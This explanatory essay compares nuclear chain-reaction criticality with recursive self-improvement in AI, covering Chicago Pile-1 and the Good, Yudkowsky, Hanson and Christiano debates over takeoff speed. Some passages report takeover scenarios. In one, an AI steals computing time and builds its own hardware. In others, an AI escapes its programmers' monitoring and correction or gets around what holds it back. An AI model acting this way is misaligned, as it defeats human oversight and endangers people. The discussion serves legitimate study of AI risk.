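# Nuclear criticality as an analogy for recursive self-improvement in AI

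## How a nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining

Nuclear criticality is the condition in which a chain reaction of splitting atoms sustains itself. Since Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, writers on AI have compared criticality with the point at which AI might begin to drive its own progress. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does part or all of the work of making better AI, which then does that work better and helps bring about the next improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-driven rise in machine intelligence far past the human level.

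A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a slow neutron will usually split, or fission, into two lighter nuclei. The split releases energy and, on average, 2.42 new neutrons. Any of these can split another nucleus, but many leak out through the surface or are captured by some other material. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training text for staff at nuclear facilities, works through an example that starts with 1,000 newly released neutrons. A few fissions by fast neutrons add 40. Then 140 escape from the core at high speed, uranium-238 captures 180 as they slow down, another 100 leak out after slowing, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the fissions that follow release 1,000 new neutrons, so k is exactly 1. Reducing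 any of these losses raises k. A bigger core loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, and purer materials capture fewer.

The multiplication factor, k, is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. If k is below 1, the pile is subcritical and the neutron population shrinks. If k is exactly 1, the pile is critical and the population holds steady. If k is above 1, the pile is supercritical and the population grows. After n generations, N neutrons become N × kⁿ, so when k is 1.002, 1,000 neutrons become about 1,105 after 50 generations.

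"Critical" is an odd word for a steady state, in which k is 1. *Chain Reactions* (2004), a Canadian course text from nuceng.ca, criticizes the term because reactor operators hold k at 1 nearly all the time. Some AI writers use the word more loosely. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a 2008 essay by the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls a pile critical whenever k is 1 or more.

### Below the critical point

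Fission continues even when k falls below 1 (Groh, 2004, *Supplement to Chapter 9 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals*). Uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously, which provides a weak source of neutrons, and engineers can add a stronger one. The fuel multiplies the neutrons from either source.

Suppose a source adds 100 neutrons in every generation and k is 0.6, an example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*. The first generation has 100 neutrons. The second has 100 fresh ones plus 60 descended from the first batch, making 160. The third has 100 + 60 + 36, or 196. Each batch dwindles, but a new one keeps arriving, and the total creeps up to 250 and stays there. In general the level settles at

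source × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = source × 1/(1 − k).

The multiple is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The same increase in k therefore raises the level more as k gets closer to 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 raises it by about a tenth, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it.

The pile also takes longer to settle as k nears 1, because the early batches take longer to die away. After n generations the shortfall from the final level is a fraction kⁿ, which gives these figures:

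| k | Final level, as a multiple of the source | Generations to reach 99% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 4,600 |

At k = 1 the sum has no limit, and the source alone raises the neutron population by the same amount each generation for as long as it runs. Above k = 1 the population grows exponentially, and the source soon stops mattering.

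Operators can estimate the critical point before they reach it by plotting the reciprocal of the neutron count. The count itself rises steeply near k = 1 and is hard to extrapolate, but its reciprocal is proportional to 1 − k, so it reaches zero at the critical point. In another of the U.S. Department of Energy's examples, the count climbs from 50 to 500 a second as operators withdraw a control rod by 12 inches. Extending the plot of the reciprocals to zero puts the critical point at about 13 inches.

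### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's group used the same method to build the first reactor. In November 1942 they began stacking graphite bricks, many holding lumps of uranium or uranium oxide, in a rackets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them far more likely to split uranium-235. Every night the group left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it.

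Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) lists the readings, which rose from 42 counts a minute at 15 layers to 470 at 36, 4,400 at 51 and 12,400 at 54. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by each reading to get a number that would reach zero at the critical size. This number fell from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54, and the curve reached zero at about layer 56. The group went on to layer 57, with strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, already in place. The finished pile was about one layer past its critical size, and the cadmium kept k below 1.

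The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with people who were there, describes how the team withdrew the cadmium control rods on 2 December. At 10:37 a.m. Fermi had the physicist George Weil pull the last rod out until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. The neutron counters sped up. Fermi pointed to where he said the trace on the chart would level off, and a few minutes later it did. Weil withdrew the rod another foot, then six inches, then further, and each time the intensity rose and leveled off. Shortly after 11:35 an automatic safety rod dropped into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi stopped the experiment for lunch.

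They resumed at two. At 3:20 they pulled the control rod out six inches, and the neutron count rose and leveled off again. Five minutes later Fermi asked for the rod to be pulled out another foot and told his colleague Arthur Compton, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." Over the next few minutes he calculated the rate of rise several times on a slide rule. The rate was constant, which meant the growth was exponential, and he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. The group shut the pile down at 3:53.

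At each plateau that day, the neutron level had been the source multiplied by 1/(1 − k), with k slightly higher each time. Pulling out the last foot of rod raised k above 1, where the formula no longer gives a plateau. Even with all the cadmium out, Fermi estimated k at only about 1.0006.

Fermi wrote in his report that the intensity doubled about every minute with the rod fully withdrawn. His "about two minutes" is the relaxation time, the time in which the intensity grows by a factor of 2.72, and it implies a doubling every 83 seconds or so. Accounts written for readers interested in AI usually say instead that the intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. That makes 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold, the figure in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page in the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 28 minutes are also doubtful. Argonne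 National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* gives the same duration, which fits a start at 3:25, but a footnote in the U.S. Department of Energy's history gives 3:36 as the accepted official time.

Judging by the power output, too, 16,000-fold is probably a large overstatement, though the growth was exponential, as Fermi said. The Atomic Heritage Foundation puts the output at half a watt by the end, which by Fermi's conversion formula is about 2.2 million counts a minute on the foil. A 16,000-fold rise to that level would have started from less than 140 counts a minute, a reading the pile had already passed when it was half built. Just before the final pull, the rod had to come out at most another foot for the pile to become critical, so the rise must have started from a much higher level.

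### Generation time and delayed neutrons

The multiplication factor measures how much the reaction grows in each generation. How much it grows per second also depends on the generation time, which is the time from one fission to the next. In a uranium pile, the generation time is an average over two very different groups of neutrons.

More than 99% are prompt neutrons, which a nucleus releases at the instant it splits. The rest are delayed neutrons, which come from the radioactive fragments of the split as those fragments decay. For uranium-235 the delayed share is 0.65%, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and the fragments fall into six groups with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.6 seconds. The average delay is about 12.5 seconds, by the figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*. A prompt neutron in a graphite pile, by contrast, lasts something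 like a millisecond before a nucleus absorbs it. The average generation time is then

0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.08 s.

Delayed neutrons, though few, account for nearly all of the average generation time of 0.08 seconds. At k = 1.0006, the neutron population doubles in about 1,155 generations, or roughly a minute and a half. Using the simple average overstates the doubling time because fragments that decay faster count for more in a growing pile. The U.S. Department of Energy's fuller formula accounts for this and gives 68 seconds, close to what Fermi measured.

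The pile was easy to control because its power grew so slowly. With the rod one centimetre from its critical position, Fermi found a relaxation time of about four hours. An operator could hold the power steady by occasionally moving the rod a centimetre or two.

It also meant that nobody could tell at a glance whether the pile had passed the critical point. If two piles with the same neutron source start with no neutrons, one at k = 0.9994 and the other at k = 1.0006, the supercritical pile has only twice as many neutrons as the other after a minute and a half. After ten minutes it has about 80 times as many, and the count in the subcritical pile has almost stopped rising. This is why Fermi needed several minutes of readings.

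If there were no delayed neutrons and k were still 1.0006, the 1,155 generations needed to double the reaction rate would take a little over a second. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the doubling time in this case as a tenth of a second, but that would require prompt neutrons to last only a tenth of a millisecond, which is too short for graphite.

The capture rate that Fermi's colleagues measured in their better graphite implies that a slow neutron would wander through pure graphite for about 11 milliseconds before a carbon nucleus captured it. In the pile, uranium absorbed about 87% of the slow neutrons and graphite 13%, so absorption came nearly eight times sooner, after about 1.5 milliseconds. nuceng.ca's *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004) lists a similar value, 0.001 seconds, for Canadian reactors that use heavy water, which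 also absorbs few neutrons. The doubling time on prompt neutrons alone would therefore have been between one and two seconds, at least ten times longer than Yudkowsky's figure. His conclusion that such a pile would have been dangerous still holds, because at 1.7 seconds per doubling the intensity rises more than 100,000-fold in half a minute, too fast for anyone moving a rod by hand to control.

### Prompt criticality

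Prompt neutrons alone could not sustain the reaction in Chicago Pile-1. Each fission led to an average of 1.0006 further fissions, but prompt neutrons caused only about 0.994 of them. Chains of prompt neutrons kept dying out, and delayed neutrons from decaying fission fragments kept restarting them, so the reaction could grow no faster than the fragments decayed.

When k reaches about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without delayed neutrons, and physicists call the pile prompt critical. Reactor engineers measure the margin above critical in dollars. One dollar equals the fraction of fission neutrons that are delayed, so a reactor one dollar above critical is prompt critical. Fermi's pile, with its rods out, was about nine cents above critical.

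The U.S. Department of Energy describes prompt criticality as a convenient marker on a continuous curve, along which the growth time shortens smoothly from the scale set by delayed neutrons to the scale set by prompt neutrons. These scales are very far apart. A graphite pile at k = 1.0006 doubles its power in about a minute. At k = 1.01, with a prompt lifetime of a millisecond, it would do so in a fifth of a second. (Both figures assume that k stays fixed, but in a reactor hot enough to be useful, temperature changes k.) A reactor that goes prompt critical can increase its power by several thousand per cent in under a second, and operators keep reactors well below that point. Weapon designers aim far above it, using conventional explosives to compress the fuel until the multiplication factor for prompt neutrons alone is about 2.3, on Yudkowsky's rough figure.

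## The case that self-improving AI has a critical point

### Turing, von Neumann and Good

Turing (1950) introduced the comparison with a nuclear reactor in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, while replying to Ada Lovelace. She had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing allowed that a person might put an idea into a machine, which would respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. A reactor below its critical size responds similarly to a neutron from outside. In a large enough reactor, the same neutron can start a disturbance that keeps growing, and Turing wondered whether minds also differed in this way.

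Turing thought human minds have a critical point. Most, he thought, are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical, and one idea may lead such a mind to a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical but did not answer. He did not consider the passage a convincing argument, and included it among his "recitations tending to produce belief".

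Turing's version of k counts ideas that lead to other ideas. A mind that is supercritical in this sense gets further with a problem but does not become a better mind. Recursive self-improvement also requires the ideas to improve the machine that has them. Turing came close to this elsewhere in the paper, when he predicted that machines would soon help to write their own programs and would modify them after observing the results of their own behaviour. He did not connect this prediction with the pile.

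The mathematician John von Neumann arrived at a threshold differently, by asking whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. Complexity seemed likely to fall with each generation, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and an automaton that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as instructions for building it. Yet living things reproduce, and their descendants have become more complex over the course of evolution.

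Von Neumann's solution was a design for a machine that copies itself, which he presented in 1949 in lectures published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. One part of the machine builds whatever a coded description specifies, and a second part copies descriptions. A controller directs the second part to copy the description, directs the first to build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. If the description covers the whole original machine, the new one is a complete replica that can copy itself in turn. If the description also covers an extra device, the new machine includes that device, and later generations inherit a random change to that part of the description like a mutation.

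Von Neumann concluded that only machines below some minimum size are limited to building machines simpler than themselves. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he had already said that above this minimum, complexity "can become self-supporting and even increasing". In 1949 he spoke of a "critical size" above which machines building machines could, if someone arranged it properly, become "explosive". For machines assembled from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the minimum was millions of parts. He admitted that he had no good estimate, and that the whole claim would stay vague until someone defined complexity properly.

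Von Neumann's design shows that a machine can build its equal. It is much weaker support for an explosion, because the improvements come from outside the machine, either from whoever writes a longer description or from chance. More complex descendants are possible above the critical size, but he gave no reason to think they would be common, or that a more complex machine would be better at producing them.

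Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine far better than people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The explosion does not follow from these premises alone. Suppose the first such machine beats its designers by 10 points on some scale of ability, and each machine then designs a successor whose gain is half the size of the last one. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Every machine builds a better one, as Good's argument requires, but the total gain over the human designers never exceeds 20 points.

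An intelligence explosion requires the gains from each round of improvement to at least hold steady. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called this the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In reactor terms, this means k is at least 1.

### A smooth cause with an abrupt effect

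Yudkowsky took up the question in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would leap ahead so suddenly. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he distinguished cascades from cycles. A cascade is a series of different events. For example, farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, the same process repeats, and its output becomes its next input. A cycle can produce a sudden change even though it is so regular.

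Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that AI improving AI forms a cycle. The gain of this cycle is the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, and it can rise smoothly as programmers make the AI a little better at the work. But the process dies out if the gain is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1, so a small change in the gain can completely change the result. Fermi's group added bricks to their pile steadily, and there was nothing special about the last layer. Even so, Yudkowsky wrote, there is "one hell of a big difference" between a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006.

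How big the difference is depends on how many times the cycle runs. The table shows the total number of improvements that would follow from a single one, counting the first:

| Rounds of the cycle | k = 0.9994 | k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 752 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | about 1,660 | about 670,000 |

After 100 rounds, the two would be hard to tell apart. Fermi's pile, with an average generation time of 0.08 seconds, went through 10,000 rounds in about 13 minutes. A research programme with week-long rounds would need 192 years. The abruptness in Yudkowsky's example is therefore due as much to the pile's short generation time as to k passing 1. With a k of 2 rather than 1.0006, a dozen rounds would be plenty.

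In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that sceptics about an intelligence explosion, who often cited the slow progress of AI research, were confusing the speed of the research with the speed of an AI. When the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, physicists needed hours or weeks of work to split a handful of nuclei. The first pile took years to achieve, but once it existed, it ran at the speed of nuclear reactions. An AI could likewise run fast even if it took a long time to develop, because transistors are much faster than neurons.

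This is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI to work at the same pace as the people who built it. It is a weaker estimate of the generation time, because a round of improvement may include running experiments or making new chips, which can take a long time however fast the AI thinks.

The chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* also gives a reason to expect more from this cycle than from earlier ones. Natural selection improves organisms but rarely improves the process of selection itself, though sexual reproduction is one exception. People accumulate knowledge, but their brains are much like those of 10,000 years ago. An AI could rewrite the program that does the rewriting. Yudkowsky inferred from this that an AI could suddenly become far more intelligent once it passed "some threshold of criticality".

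However, a program that can rewrite itself, whether or not it is an AI, may still have a k well below 1. One of Yudkowsky's own examples is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose that running it on itself makes it 20 per cent faster, and that each gain in speed lets it find a further gain one-fifth as large. Its total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and never exceeds 25. This follows the formula for a subcritical pile, 1/(1 − k), with k at 0.2.

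Yudkowsky expected an AI to grow less evenly than a nuclear pile. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he called the analogy "inexact" because one fission is much like another, but nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each improvement has to be a new invention. There is also no common unit for counting discoveries. He suggested looking at the process broadly enough that these differences matter less, and then asking, "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?"

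As Yudkowsky acknowledged, that question has a useful answer only if improvements trigger further improvements fairly regularly, but they may not. If an AI finds the easiest improvements first, k will fall as it uses them up, and could drop from above 1 to below it. Fermi's pile did not have this problem because it ran for less than half an hour and used up almost none of its uranium. Each improvement might also make the AI better at finding the next, which would raise k. The argument from cycles does not establish which effect is stronger.

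One reader of the post commented that the story of the pile was a fine example of a cycle causing a sudden change, but contained nothing that Hanson would have disputed. Another, who was defending Yudkowsky's side, conceded that without a mathematical or physical model the story showed only that such a takeoff was plausible. That seems right. Fermi could predict the layer at which his pile would become critical because he had measured its approach to that point, but in 2008 nobody had a comparable measurement for AI.

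Yudkowsky concluded in the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that people could not count on a warning long in advance, so they had to work out how to make AI safe before anyone built it. The pile is rather poor support for the claim about warning. Someone who knew no physics and had only the indium foil readings would have seen them almost triple between layers 51 and 54, before the pile reached its critical size. If AI research behaved like a subcritical pile, each improvement made by people would lead to more and more improvements by AI as k approached 1, and developers could notice. They might still get no warning if a single new technique took k from well below 1 to well above it, or if they did not record the right quantity.

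He acknowledged other motives for assuming large jumps. One was caution, since a plan that can cope with a sudden jump is safer than one that cannot. Another was to discourage people from trying to build AI they do not understand. He also thought large jumps were likely, and only this last reason bears on whether AI has a critical point.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the matter as an open research problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he asked what return an AI gets when it invests its thinking in improving its ability to think. He described k as the "return on investment" for neutrons, and set out three possible cases for AI, with the argument supporters of each might make.

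In the "intelligence fizzle", k is less than 1. The argument comes from computer science, where many problems require searching a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Each further step in performance then takes several times as much computing as the last, so returns grow only as the logarithm of the work. Suppose an AI does 1,000 units of work on itself and the return is the base-10 logarithm of that, or 3 units. If it puts those 3 units back into improving itself, its return rises to the logarithm of 1,003, about 3.0013. Another round adds less than a millionth of a unit. Each gain is about 0.0004 times the one before, far below the critical value of 1.

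Yudkowsky imagined a world like this in which engineers build an AI as clever as von Neumann. It achieves less than the real von Neumann did, because scientists have already made the easy discoveries, and a million copies of it achieve only a little more than one. Chess gave the argument some support, since exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. But chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, which suggests that an AI might do better by improving its methods than by adding computing power.

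The argument for an "intelligence combustion", in which k is slightly above 1, rests on economic history. The world economy is full of intelligent people who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. AI might just join this process. Any single system would contribute little compared with more than seven billion people, so AI progress would at first depend mostly on the wider economy. As AI grew cheaper and did more of the work, growth would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description, and cited Hanson's forecast that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

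It is hard to estimate k from economic growth, though, because k also depends on the generation time, which here is how long one round of reinvestment takes. If an economy grows 3 per cent a year, k is 1.03 if a round takes one year and about 1.34 if it takes ten. Steady exponential growth therefore shows that k is above 1, but not how far above. A figure for the whole economy, in which people also save money and build roads, may not apply to AI research either.

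The "intelligence explosion" corresponds to k well above 1 on prompt neutrons alone. Yudkowsky argued for this case from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so natural selection does not seem to have had steeply diminishing returns in producing better brains. People have since invented agriculture, science and computers, but could not use these advances to make their own brains larger or faster. An AI could use its advances that way, so it ought to grow much faster than human civilization has.

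A footnote in the paper calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". A more basic limitation is that the comparison concerns only how hard brains are for an outside process to improve. It is evidence against the logarithmic returns of the fizzle, and so a reason to think that k could be higher than the fizzle's supporters suppose. Showing that k is above 1 would also require knowing how good an AI of a given ability is at making the improvements.

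"Prompt" here refers to how soon an AI can use its gains. A prompt-critical AI, in Yudkowsky's sense, can reinvest them quickly, for example by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers, and does not have to wait for anyone to build a new chip factory. In his scenario the AI uses up these quick gains and by then is clever enough to predict the structure of proteins. It orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, uses them to build microscopic factories, and makes its own faster hardware. (DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program that did not improve itself, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, so that particular feat turned out to need far less than an intelligence explosion.)

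The distinction between prompt and delayed gains is probably the most useful idea the paper takes from reactor physics. AI development could have a k above 1 overall but below 1 on software alone. It would then resemble Fermi's pile, and chip factories would limit how fast it grew. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter used "prompt critical" for an AI that decides to improve itself at full speed after its designers have failed to make it friendly. The 2013 meaning is closer to the physics, in which prompt criticality does not involve a choice.

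The three cases differ in more than k. A system with a k of 2 that needed a new factory for every round would fall somewhere between combustion and explosion. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the cases were points on a spectrum that combined several factors that could vary separately.

In a footnote to his first mention of the pile, he also wrote that uranium atoms are not intelligent, so an intelligence explosion need not resemble a nuclear pile, and that "No argument by analogy is intended". He wanted to start with a simple process before moving to a complicated one. The paper mostly does not argue by analogy, since its arguments for the three cases come from computer science, economics and evolution. He also pointed out differences, including that an AI, unlike uranium, might try to get around whatever was holding it back.

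Good wrote as though an explosion would follow from any machine that could design a better one. The analogy with the pile lets someone who expects a fizzle and someone who expects an explosion state their disagreement as one about the size of k, and look for evidence about it. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate k for AI as exactly as Fermi had for the pile, because nobody understood thinking as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He hoped for an answer to the rougher question of whether AI that keeps working on itself would eventually take off.

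The example of the pile probably also makes the argument more persuasive, whatever the footnote was meant to do. Readers reach the three cases just after a passage on how badly things might have gone for the students of the University of Chicago if Fermi had simply piled on bricks to see what would happen. Later accounts have sometimes made the comparison more alarming. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* says people often describe recursive self-improvement as similar to the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. It cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but the example there is a reactor that ran slowly enough for Fermi to control it by hand.

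### Smooth trends and the human brain

In 2013 there was little evidence about AI itself, but by 2025 people had measurements to debate. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had found that the length of tasks these systems could complete was growing along a fairly smooth exponential curve. Some people found this reassuring because a smooth curve suggests that AI will keep improving predictably.

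Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the inference in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They again use the example of the chain reaction, where adding a little uranium can completely change the result even though the neutrons are the same as before. They call this a "threshold effect" and argue that feedback loops often cause such effects. AI that builds smarter AI would be such a loop.

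This is a good reply to people who are reassured by the curve, because a smooth rise in one measure of ability does not show that the consequences will be smooth. But we would also expect a smooth curve if there were no threshold, so Yudkowsky and Soares need another reason to believe in one. The main reason they offer is the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times as large. It has no extra module for engineering, and our ancestors' brains grew by small steps. Yet humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence of at least one threshold in intelligence, and think that if such a jump happened with humans, it can probably happen with AI. Yudkowsky had also argued, in his earlier chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that natural selection did not suddenly become more powerful when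 humans appeared. The pressure on hominid brains was more or less steady for millions of years, but their abilities still jumped.

The comparison is good evidence that a modest change in a brain can have enormous consequences, but weaker evidence that self-improvement has a critical point. Humans reached the moon without redesigning their brains, which have barely changed in the last 10,000 years, though nearly everything that separates a modern city from a Stone Age camp dates from that time. Most of the gap probably comes from language and from knowledge that each generation adds to and passes on. That process could be called supercritical, but it is cultural, and AI systems benefit from it from the start because they learn from what people have written. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI.

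Size alone does not seem to be what matters either. By the figures in Yudkowsky and Soares's notes, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-4, about four years later, had perhaps 1.8 trillion. That is roughly a 1,200-fold increase, or about five successive quadruplings, each comparable to the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models became far more capable, but none of these steps set off a runaway process. Yudkowsky and Soares write that one more three- or fourfold increase might be enough, or that AI might need a new design and another decade of research. Long-term memory and the ability to keep learning might also be missing. They say that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close AI is to them.

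Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their wider case does not depend on whether self-improving AI has a critical point. They argue in the book that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, everyone will die. For that argument, it is enough that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world, whether quickly or slowly, until it surpasses people. Thresholds matter to Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because they leave less time to act. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave thresholds a larger role, arguing that because an AI might jump so far ahead, no safety method could assume that programmers would still be able to monitor it or rewrite it against its will.

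## The case that the comparison misleads

### Unequal discoveries

Yudkowsky conceded in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that improvements to an AI are less alike than neutrons, but he still thought it made sense to ask for their average k. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post with a comment by Hanson that makes that average look harder to estimate. Hanson wrote that insights vary enormously in how many problems they help to solve, and probably follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few very large ones.

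Rare improvements that lead to many others can make an average misleading. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 improvements lead to half a further improvement each, on average, and the remaining one leads to 1,000. The average k is about 1.5, well above critical. But a laboratory that makes 100 improvements has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the big one, in which case it will measure a k of about 0.5, like that of a pile nowhere near critical. If the number of further improvements follows some power laws, the average never settles, however many cases the laboratory counts.

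Neutrons vary too. Many escape or are absorbed by something other than fuel, and fissions do not all release the same number of new ones. The average is still a reliable guide because there are so many neutrons. At half a watt, Fermi's pile was splitting about 15 billion nuclei a second, so chance variations evened out. They would not even out in a process with only a few chains. If each improvement has a 60 per cent chance of leading to two more and a 40 per cent chance of leading to none, k is 1.2, yet two-thirds of the chains that start from a single improvement die out. With ten separate chains, the chance that all of them die out is less than 2 per cent.

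The best reply is that economists already average over discoveries. Yudkowsky had written in the same post that they rarely measure how many discoveries it takes to produce a new one. Hanson and another commenter pointed him to research on "endogenous growth", which treats new ideas as a product of the economy itself, and Yudkowsky took the remark back. Discoveries don't have to be alike to be averaged this way, but there must be enough of them for the big ones to turn up fairly regularly.

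Whether AI research meets that condition is an empirical question. An average k is meaningful if most progress comes from thousands of small refinements, but nobody could measure k reliably in advance if most progress comes from a handful of big ideas. Hanson favours the view that progress comes from many small refinements, which makes a sudden explosion less likely but k easier to measure.

### Fuel and neutrons

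The pile came up again when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how suddenly AI would take off. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that even simple models of self-improvement do not behave so smoothly, because there is a "very huge gap" between what happens at a k of 0.999 and at a k of 1.001.

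One reader of the exchange thought this was a poor example. A pile has two separate quantities: the fissile material, which determines k, and the neutrons, which multiply. Adding neutrons doesn't change k, so if k is 0.99, the reaction will die down however many neutrons someone fires into the pile. The simplest models of self-improving AI have only one quantity, intelligence, which both does the improving and is improved.

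The commenter Maxwell made the related point that a chain reaction is not recursion, because an atom that has split cannot split again. The reaction spreads to other atoms and splits them in the same way, without anything in the pile getting better at splitting atoms.

When k is fixed, each generation is the same multiple of the one before, so growth above the critical point is exponential. If improvements also change k, growth can become faster than exponential or fade away. In the table, k starts at 1.1 in every row, and each figure is the size of the latest improvement as a multiple of the first.

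| What happens to k | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.1 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 17 |
| Rises by 0.02 each round | 5.6 | 150 | about 15,000 |
| Falls by 0.02 each round | 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.0009 |

In the bottom row, k drops below 1 in the seventh round, so the process dies out even though it started supercritical. Someone who measured k only once, at the start, could not tell which row the process would follow. They would also need to know which way k was moving, and how fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) allows for such changes by letting the growth rate depend on the AI's current ability.

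The reader who raised the objection suggested fire as a better model. Burning wood gives off heat, which ignites the wood around it, so the heat a fire produces also determines whether it spreads. The same log can sit unburnt for years or burn completely, depending on how hot it gets. If AI worked like this, the critical point would be a level of intelligence. Human programmers could push a system past that point by making it intelligent enough to keep improving itself without them, whereas adding neutrons to a subcritical pile cannot make its reaction self-sustaining.

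Fire does not quite fit either, since it needs fuel as well as heat and goes out when the fuel is gone. Physicists also deal with reactors whose k changes. Fermi's pile kept a nearly constant k because it ran at half a watt and barely warmed up, but in a power reactor the reaction heats the core, which changes k. In a breeder reactor, some of the neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which is new fuel. This is perhaps the nearest nuclear counterpart to an improvement that makes further improvements easier, though breeding a useful amount of plutonium takes years. So the objection counts against Fermi's pile as a model of how AI would grow, but not against the idea of a critical point.

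### One project or a whole economy

Hanson's main objection in the 2008 debate concerned who would do the improving. He asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool, which has picked out a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep its best improvements to itself, use them to make still better tools, and continue until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

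The nearest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. His team built many of them, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco. Engelbart had the right idea decades early, a skilled team and a tighter loop of self-improvement than most inventors get. Yet his tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

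Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up in a large community of people who make and use such tools. He returned to the argument in 2014 after reading *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom took seriously the possibility that one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson replied that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which call for thousands of good software modules. To pull ahead, the project would have to improve its modules faster than the rest of the world combined, while everyone else was trying to do the same and benefiting from much the same feedback. He compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging one.

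In nuclear terms, Hanson was denying that an AI project is a closed pile. Its ideas leak out to rivals, and many more leak in. A small lump of uranium is subcritical because too many neutrons escape through its surface. A single company might be subcritical for a similar reason, even if the economy around it is not. Secrecy would stop ideas from leaking out, but Hanson pointed out that a company that sells nothing earns nothing to spend on research.

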